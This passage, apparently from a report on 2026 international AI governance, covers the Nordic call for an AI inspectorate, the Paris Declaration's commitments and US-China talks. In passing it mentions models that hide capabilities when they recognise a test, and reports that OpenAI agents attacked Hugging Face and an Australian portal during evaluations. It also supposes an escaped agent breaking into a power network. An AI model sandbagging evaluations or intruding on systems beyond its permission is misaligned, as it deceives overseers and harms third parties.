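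The group has far fewer members than the 89 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but they agreed to a much more specific text. South Africa, which had not endorsed the New Delhi declaration, signed this one. Kenya has no frontier developer, but its testers already take part in the institute network, and it could gain from the promised access to "trusted evaluation" in every region.

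The Emirati signature is more surprising. Norway and Finland have no frontier company that mandatory testing would slow down, so they give up little by asking for it. The Emirates have two developers that made the Seoul commitments, and a data-centre project with the United States, which did not join the call. Abu Dhabi may have judged the risk small because the text is not binding, or may have wanted a place among the drafters of any later rules before it hosts the 2028 summit.

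Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* adds South Korea. The new entrant states therefore split, as Norway, Singapore and the Emirates signed but India and South Korea did not. No permanent member of the Security Council signed at the launch, and Canada and Germany were the only G7 governments that did.

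Mesazhi also reports that Washington and Beijing had rejected calls to slow AI development, but this explains little because the signatories do not ask for a slowdown. The US government's objection to any global governance of AI, which it had repeated in New Delhi, better explains its absence. China's absence is harder to understand, since it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and the signatories make their largest proposal to the UN. Beijing may have disliked the idea of giving outside evaluators access to Chinese models, or preferred to wait for Xi Jinping's meeting with Donald Trump three days later.

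Britain and France may have wanted to write their own texts, as ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, preferred to develop safety standards through the G20 during Britain's 2027 presidency. In November, France produced its own text, which Norway and Finland also signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

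A radio presenter asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call of this kind changes. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that he more or less conceded it would not change much. But he argued that Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic means available, because a few companies in a few countries control the research while its consequences are global.

### What an AI inspectorate could measure

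According to Anews, Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a similar comparison in New Delhi. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check each declaration. They count and weigh items, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They also have a physical quantity to look for, about 8 kilograms in the case of plutonium, which the agency treats as enough that it cannot rule out a bomb.

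AI has no single equivalent of plutonium, but inspectors could check several things.

| Object | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Compare sales records with the chips in each data centre | Smuggling, and chips sold before the records began |
| Computation used in training | Multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time | The total does not reveal what the chips were doing |
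| Dangerous capabilities | Test the model | A model may recognise the test and hide what it can do |
| Model weights | Inspect the developer's security | A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place |

Computation is the most promising of these because large training runs need a lot of equipment. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, for example, is a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40% efficiency, completes 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. A run at the threshold therefore needs 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 2,900 chips running for 100 days. Hiding that many chips is possible but difficult, especially if inspectors also have the manufacturer's sales records.

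A fixed threshold would become outdated as training methods improved. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could produce an equally capable model in the same 100 days with about 360 chips instead of 2,900. Many more buildings can hold 360 chips than 2,900. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen in this way. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each time it would have more sites to inspect and more companies complaining.

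Researchers have published fairly detailed proposals for doing this. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights they are working on. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the recorded run could have produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, drafted a full treaty in 2025. Under its plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban some kinds of research. The institute acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

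Both proposals require much more than the leaders asked for in September. Inspectors would need a register of chips, access to developers' records and the right to visit data centres, especially in the United States and China, neither of which signed the Call. They would also have to test the models themselves, because the Call's thresholds concern capabilities, and enforcing a limit on computation would not show whether a particular model can help a terrorist or deceive its operators.

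The IAEA's history is a mixed precedent. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at the sites they offer, so an AI agency with the same exemption could inspect almost everyone except the leading developers. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared sites. An AI agency limited to declared data centres could likewise miss undeclared ones. Governments later agreed on stronger powers for the IAEA, but they apply only in states that separately accept them.

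However, the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its present work. An AI institution could also begin with standards and emergency meetings and take on inspections later. The nuclear system also offers states that give up weapons help with civilian technology. The Call's signatories hint at a similar bargain when they ask for oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits, but they offer poorer countries no chips or models. Two signatories have direct experience of the nuclear bargain. South Africa dismantled its own nuclear weapons and let inspectors confirm it, and Kazakhstan gave up those it had inherited from the Soviet Union.

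Støre's comparison is therefore a better description of what an institution might become than of what he and Stubb proposed. Guterres welcomed the idea in the same cautious terms as the Call, urging UN members to "explore" an institution.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the launch. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted to strengthen safeguards without delay and organise global governance of AI, ChannelNews reported. He proposed that governments set the rules within the UN and with companies. His position is close to what the Call's signatories wanted, so France more likely objected to joining someone else's text than to its contents.

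Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested three steps to the Council. Governments should start with narrow agreements that every member can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. They should then build evaluation and verification systems that keep pace with AI development, so that states can see what frontier models can do and check one another's compliance. Finally, they should agree on norms for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and on a system for notifying one another of AI incidents that significantly affect global security.

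Most of this overlaps with the Call, but Amodei began with a prohibition that rivals might accept now, whereas Støre and Stubb put a possible institution at the end of a list of general demands. His order seems more practical, but the ban he chose would add little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, but it has no inspectorate. Governments lack a way to find out whether a model could help someone break the existing rule, and getting one depends on Amodei's second step.

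The Security Council is in some ways a better place than the General Assembly for such a measure, because it can impose duties on every UN member. It did so in 2004, when it required all states to prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to have dangerous models tested, but any permanent member, including the United States and China, could veto it.

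### Enforcing existing law first

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, objected that governments should enforce existing law before seeking new controls. The objection applies most directly to the European signatories. Eight of them belong to the European Union, and von der Leyen heads the body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Her officials can already require companies to do several of the things she is asking for. A fine against one developer might influence the others more than a new institution that takes ten years to negotiate.

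This argument works less well outside Europe. Kenya and Singapore have no comparable law, and a small market that passed one would have trouble enforcing it against a company in California. The AI Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, but a developer may test a dangerous model for months before selling it. During that time, an AI agent could break into a hospital's computer systems in Oslo or Nairobi.

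Enforcement and negotiation also do not have to compete for the same resources. The Commission's AI Office can investigate a company while diplomats discuss an institution, and its experience would help the diplomats decide what inspectors need to see. AlgorithmWatch's point matters most if leaders use the negotiations as an excuse to delay enforcement. The Union's decision to defer its rules for high-risk systems gives some reason to worry that they will.

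### After the launch

Støre and Stubb held their follow-up meeting online on 28 October (Calea Europeană, *Dan Neculăescu*, 2026). Støre said afterwards the participants had agreed that governments cannot ignore the warnings about AI's potential risks (Cotidianul, *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*). Experts from interested states will study how to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

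Romania, which had not signed at the launch, sent its foreign minister and offered to share its expertise. His ministry also raised disinformation and the military use of AI, neither of which appears in the Call. Støre and Stubb may face the same choice as the summit hosts, between including more countries and reaching a precise agreement, because each new participant brings more subjects to negotiate. The group also could not create the institution alone, because even a majority in the General Assembly cannot order the United States or China to admit inspectors.

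Some of the follow-up is happening in smaller European forums. Before a European Council meeting on AI, Finland and Estonia wrote to other EU governments asking for a common plan for responding to serious AI incidents and an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which relays Politico's account of the letter, also reports that Hungary proposed a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, and a team of evaluators with security clearance. These proposals are modest, but they fill in details that the Call left out, such as whom a government should contact.

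Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November, Norway also agreed with Britain to explore closer work between AI Norway and the British AI Security Institute on testing and evaluation. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers said they would look for ways for the two countries' international initiatives to reinforce each other. The agreement could give Norway practical experience of testing frontier models, which it would not gain from signing a declaration.

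Burnham still planned a separate coalition, which he intended to outline at the G20 meeting in Florida in December, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported. The G20 includes all seven AI powers that stayed out of the Call, among them the United States and China. Norway, Finland, Singapore, Kenya and the Emirates are not members, so they would need an invitation from the host to take part.

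## The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, November 2026

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a joint text on the safety of frontier models at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris and by video. The latest published list has nine governments, including those of Britain, Japan and Norway, and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, and developers promised to have a way to shut their models down. The declaration is voluntary and has no deadlines. The Élysée, the French president's office, calls it the Paris Call, while the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration. It is separate from the statement issued at the Paris summit in February 2025.

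### One document for governments and companies

In Seoul, companies made their own commitments and government leaders only noted them. In the Norwegian and Finnish call of September 2026, leaders made demands of companies that had not signed. In Paris, leaders and companies signed the same text, which assigns some tasks to "policy makers", some to "developers of frontier models" and some to everyone.

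The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). This is true only in a narrow sense, because several companies had already joined governments in the Bletchley statement on testing. But they promised very little of their own there, whereas the Paris text lists actions developers will take.

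A joint text helps governments because a company cannot later claim it never accepted the demands, but it also lets companies bargain over the clauses about themselves. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company would have good reason to ask for those words, though no public draft shows who proposed them.

### From the G7 lunch at Evian to the Paris meeting

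The signatories cite an AI meeting at the G7 summit in Evian as part of the groundwork for the declaration. Leaders discussed AI with company executives on 17 June 2026, at a working lunch on its "safe, rapid and effective deployment". G7 digital ministers had met in Paris on 29 May, but their main results were a common approach to protecting children online and a tool to help small businesses adopt AI, according to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*.

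*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) listed the expected guests as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and of one smaller developer from each G7 country except the United States: Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (the United Kingdom).

Access to American models was as pressing as safety. A week earlier, the US government had barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over an unspecified national security concern, and Anthropic had to suspend access for every customer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said this showed the need to "build out and diversify". In Evian, Macron urged the United States to share its most advanced AI and asked the rich democracies to cooperate on regulation, while OpenAI's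 Sam Altman called for an "international forum" (WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026)).

All but one of the nine companies on the Evian guest list, Google DeepMind, signed the first version of the Paris text. The guest list probably explains why the signatories of a declaration on frontier models include Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Black Forest Labs, which is best known for image generators. Microsoft and Hugging Face also signed.

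About 50 people took part in the November meeting, including the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Macron wrote afterwards that "we secured commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). He was exaggerating, because the United States did not sign.

### Who promises what

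*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives the declaration's full text. The promises in its three commitments differ greatly in strength.

| Subject | Who promises | Main wording | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | "building on existing frameworks" |
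| Publication of results | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive findings" |
| Safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | No promise to pass a law |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | None, but no audience named |
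| Independent evaluation | Developers | "support" | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Only operations "within their control" |
| Incident reports | All signatories | "recognize the value of" | No duty to report |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Concerns must rest on "reasonable grounds" |

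### Common evaluations and a public repository

Under the first commitment, signatories will focus on loss of control and on dangerous misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The governments that met in Paris in February 2025 mentioned none of these dangers. The signatories want the network of government testing institutes to help make test results comparable between countries. Britain could organise much of this work because, according to the UK government, it became the network's coordinator in December 2025.

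The public repository could hold test protocols, benchmarks and the results of stress tests. It would be most useful to countries without testers of their own. Before a ministry in Sierra Leone bought a model, for example, an official could look up how easily testers had tricked it into helping with a cyberattack.

However, the declaration does not say who will run the repository or decide which findings are sensitive. Developers have good reason to keep some results private. For example, detailed results from testing how much a model helps with biological weapons could help someone build one. But a company could give the same reason for withholding a result that is merely embarrassing.

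Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). The "common framework" may therefore consist of shared tests alongside different national rules. Such a framework would still be useful, because countries can agree on how to measure a risk even if they disagree about how much of it to accept.

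### Responsibility and the means to shut a model down

The second commitment contains the declaration's strictest phrase, a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards, under national authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much it requires depends on which standards exist. The promise adds little in the European Union, where the AI Act already sets duties for frontier developers, and there is nothing to comply with in a country that has no standards. But the clause covers standards that authorities "recognize" as well as those they write, and the authorities need not be those of a company's home country. A government could plausibly argue that OpenAI has promised to follow a standard that Britain or Japan recognises, even a voluntary one.

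The developers' own clause supports independent evaluation less strongly. It uses "appropriate" twice and refers to existing arrangements, so a company that already gives one government institute some access could comply without changing anything.

The shutdown promise is more novel. Developers commit to mechanisms for restricting, pausing or stopping their models, "including during training and internal use". OpenAI and Hugging Face have both signed the declaration, and this wording fits the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

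The developers promise to have a shutdown mechanism but do not say what would make them use it, whereas the Seoul signatories had tied their promise to stop to a threshold. The phrase "within their control" also excludes downloaded copies of open models, such as Mistral's, and any agent that has moved to another company's computers, which is when a shutdown would matter most.

Developers only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards from open models, for instance through abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also want to preserve open weights' benefits for research, but offer no method of doing so while addressing that danger.

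### Incidents, early warning and whistleblowers

In the third commitment, the signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" but give few details. They "recognize the value of" agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious ones, including early signs of serious harm. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If a model being trained in San Francisco broke into a hospital's computer systems in Oslo, the declaration would not require its developer to tell the Norwegian government, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

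Governments make a firmer promise to whistleblowers. They will offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This could matter a great deal, because employees often learn about a dangerous test result long before officials do. Governments would probably need laws to make the protection effective, but the declaration does not mention any.

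Most of the employees with the relevant knowledge work in the United States, which has not signed. A researcher at Anthropic could report a concern through a French channel, but French law would not easily stop an employer in California from dismissing her. The companies could have filled this gap by promising not to retaliate, but they only "recognize the importance" of internal reporting lines that protect researchers.

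### The Canadian and Dutch copies

The list of signatories changed within a day. Canada published its copy on 9 November and last edited it that evening. The Dutch government published its copy late the next morning. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) states that the text remained open to new endorsements.

| | Canadian copy, 9 November | Dutch copy, 10 November |
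|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society and research groups | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |
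| Areas that need immediate results | Transparency, incident reporting, risk management | The same, with verification |

The Dutch list is the latest available and the best guide to who has signed. It is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or the Dutch government left it out by mistake. The civil society groups may be missing simply because the Dutch list includes only governments and companies.

The word "verification" also appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency posted on the evening of the meeting, so the Dutch government did not add it on its own initiative. Canada's page seems to have been posted about an hour before the French one, so Canada probably had a slightly older draft. The change makes little practical difference, since the signatories set up no means of verifying anything. But it puts Anthropic and OpenAI on record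 as agreeing that results on verification are urgent, and governments can quote that back to them.

### Who signed and who did not

The first six governments were France and five signatories of the September call. Fifteen other signatories, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, appear on neither list. The French presidency did not name them as participants, so France may not have invited them. The European Union is also missing, although Ursula von der Leyen had signed the call.

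All the national leaders named as taking part had signed by the next day. Bahrain and Sierra Leone were the least expected signatories, as neither has a frontier developer. Bahrain holds an elected seat on the Security Council in 2026 and 2027, so it was a member when France convened the Council to discuss AI in September. Sierra Leone had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration or the 2025 Paris statement. Their signatures allowed France to show support from outside the rich democracies, but no public record shows that either country contributed to the wording. Norway was the only one of the main new entrant states to sign, as India and South Korea did not.

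Only five of the nine companies had made the Seoul commitments, but the list includes OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers. No Chinese company appears on either copy of the list, and neither do Google, Meta and xAI, which had all signed in Seoul. It is not publicly known which of the absent companies declined and which were not invited.

The US government's absence matters more than any company's, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have to obey its orders. If Washington again barred non-Americans from a model, as it did in June, Anthropic could not let a Japanese or Norwegian institute test it, whatever the company had promised in Paris. The signatories' call for a "regulatory framework" and their praise for the UN's work may have put off an administration that rejects global governance of AI. Still, the administration sent the Treasury Secretary, which suggests more interest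 than a boycott would.

### Criticism and the first weeks

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Stanciuc also notes that the companies have no shared limits on risk. Libnanews reported that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions.

The lack of shared limits is a more serious problem than the lack of sanctions, which nobody expects in a voluntary text. If tests showed that a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, its developer could disclose the danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promises, unless a national standard forbade the release. A defender of the declaration could fairly reply that governments cannot agree on a limit until they measure the risk in the same way, but this argument would be more convincing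 if the signatories had set a date for discussing limits.

Some of the companies' critics also signed the declaration, according to the Canadian copy, including SaferAI, whose researchers had given the developers' safety frameworks low scores, and Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. These critics presumably thought a weak joint text was better than none.

By early December there was no public sign of the common framework or the repository. Britain and Norway made an agreement on testing three days after the meeting, which fits the first commitment, although they did not need the declaration to do so. Macron's next large AI meeting at the Élysée, on 2 December, was about speeding up European development. "Europeans have no other choice but to accelerate," he said, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). The Dutch and Finnish leaders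 attended, and Mistral and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML announced plans for European computing capacity to support advanced models. More development in Europe would bring more frontier AI under the signatories' laws, but also give them a commercial reason to keep those laws light.

### Britain's signature and its plans for the G20

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described Britain as "noticeably absent" from the September call. Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead wanted to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, and presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). That role gave Britain some reason to avoid signing a text that the United States had not joined. At the UN on 23 September, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with Washington while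 promoting global rules that Donald Trump rejects (Stan, 2026, *Rise to this moment*).

Seven weeks later Britain signed in Paris, though apparently with some delay. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published on the evening of the meeting, describes Burnham's part in the discussion but does not mention a signature. In 2025 ministers had objected, among other things, that the Paris summit's statement did not sufficiently address national security. The new declaration met that objection by putting cyberattacks and weapons first.

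The Paris Declaration is the first summit declaration or international call since Bletchley that Britain has joined without the United States. It counts against the suspicion, common in February 2025, that Britain simply follows the United States on AI. But Burnham was not prime minister then, so the change may reflect a new leader more than a lasting policy.

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good. The first three largely cover subjects already in the Paris text. Burnham hopes to get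 agreement at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

He warned MPs that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement, a more urgent reason for acting than the Paris signatories had given. The government's AI Security Institute was more cautious, calling the pace of progress "highly uncertain", but it too warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

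Britain has also promised that the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and offer its expertise to other countries. In October, ministers said they would consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. Such a law would go well beyond the Paris declaration, whose signatories only recognised the value of better reporting.

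Agreement is harder to reach in the G20 than at Macron's meeting, because the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays an analysis by Politico, reports that few people know what form the compact will take and that Burnham will probably avoid any major step in Miami and begin with private talks. One senior figure familiar with the discussions suggested an approach close to a "coalition of the willing". A compact that every member accepts could be as undemanding as the New Delhi declaration. A coalition could ask for more, but it might lack the support of Washington and Beijing, as the Paris text does.

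## The talks between the United States and China, and the coalitions each is building

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, according to the White House, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to reports from mid-November, the channel was not yet working. Both governments are also gathering partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure AI supply chains, and ten of its participants signed a declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. In July, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

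### From Geneva to Lima, 2024

The officials who met in Geneva probably did not discuss who decides on the use of nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. That November, at a summit in Lima of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI systems, must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both the White House statement and the official Chinese summary of the meeting included this point.

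This is still the best-documented agreement between the two countries on AI, because each government put it in writing. It was also unusual, since Washington had spent months trying to overcome Beijing's resistance to nuclear arms talks, and official talks had resumed only briefly before stalling.

Neither leader gave up much. They promised human control over the decision itself, but did not mention the systems that detect an attack or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to react to an AI system's warning still controls the decision, though he may have no independent way to check the warning. They also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which does not rule out any specific use. Still, a promise that is easy to make can help if each side merely suspects the other of planning to automate its arsenal.

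### The September 2026 agreement

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments set up boards for trade and investment. Observers disagreed about what the visit did for AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, wrote that the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, pointed out that the trade board appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room".

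Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held a separate discussion on AI in New York on 20 September, where the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says only that the teams held dialogues on it.

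Xi then came to Washington for a summit. Late on 25 September, after it ended, the White House published the results in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). The fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The dialogue does not commit either country to do anything with its own developers.

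The document does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. Beijing did not immediately comment on the American announcement, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

The leaders also described the purpose of the talks differently. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to ensure AI is "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi's language was more cautious, but he named no measure to ensure this control and did not offer to slow Chinese companies down.

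Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. This American limit would allow a hotline and an exchange of testing methods but not a joint inspectorate. It is unclear whether it would allow a shared capability threshold.

### The American term "super intelligence"

The Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026, according to Tseng (2026) in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* for The Epoch Times. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

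Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, whereas the administration's term, SI, covers even a hospital's scheduling software. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence", by which she means systems more capable than today's, but a reader used to the official term could think she wants to abolish the whole industry.

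According to the White House, China also agreed to use the term. Chinese officials still seem to say "artificial intelligence", at least in translation. The foreign ministry did so in November, and so did Xinhua when it reported Xi's remarks to Trump. The term does not help in deciding what to report through the incident channel, because an "SI incident" could involve anything from a faulty chatbot to an autonomous weapon.

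### How the incident channel would work

If an AI agent under test at an American company escaped and broke into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American computers and could not easily tell whether it was an accident or a military operation. An American official could use the channel to explain what had happened and send technical details to help the engineers recognise and stop the agent. Such an incident is plausible because OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

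Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Both are meant to stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis. But Moscow and Washington controlled their own missiles, whereas a private company usually runs the AI system and is the first to learn that something has gone wrong. Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents that a company has noticed and reported, so the warning could arrive after the crisis is over.

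Each side would also need a reason to believe the other. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. Computer logs from the company would make an honest explanation more convincing, but they might also reveal how its model works or expose a weakness that the other side could exploit.

The channel is not working yet, as far as is publicly known. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that the channel was not operational and that the two sides had communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details were due in the following days. Direct contact may be enough when Bessent and He can reach each other, but both have many other duties and may not be available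 at night.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the week before that the two sides would work on ways to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems, but the result that drew the most attention concerned military AI.

In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the major achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Xinhua's account alongside Bessent's. In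 Xinhua's account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's proposal, as reported, is about AI in general and does not mention weapons or armies.

| Meeting | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written statements from both governments |
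| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel and the term SI | White House fact sheet |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks at a press conference |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A call to prevent security risks together | Xinhua's report of Xi's words |

Bessent was well placed to know what the leaders had agreed, and an oral understanding between presidents can affect what their officials do. But he described its scope in different ways. At one point he said it covered "any military decisions". He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. A drone that selected and attacked a single truck would violate the broadest version, but probably not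 the others.

"Involved" is just as vague, because it could mean that a person approves each strike, watches a screen with the power to cancel one, or chooses the targets for a whole week in advance. An outsider who saw only the explosion could not tell which had happened. Verification would therefore require access to military software or records, which neither country has offered.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the leaders' understanding because commanders under pressure might otherwise rely on a machine's recommendations. He said that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He also complained that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Writing such scenarios together would be a modest first task for the dialogue, and it would require officials to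 decide what "involved" means in each.

The American armed forces want more autonomy too. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The command is consistent with the understanding if people approve what its machines do. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in the use of military AI. Congress has not passed them. If it did, law as well as Trump's word would support the American side of the understanding.

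Trump's account of Shenzhen went beyond military AI. He told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Yet he had told APEC's leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Some coverage, such as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), presented the two leaders as opposed. Trump's statements are consistent if he accepts rules that two governments negotiate and rejects rules that an international body writes for everyone. That position would disadvantage the smaller countries that have asked for a say.

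### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed an agreement on protecting AI technology from "hostile actors", without naming China.

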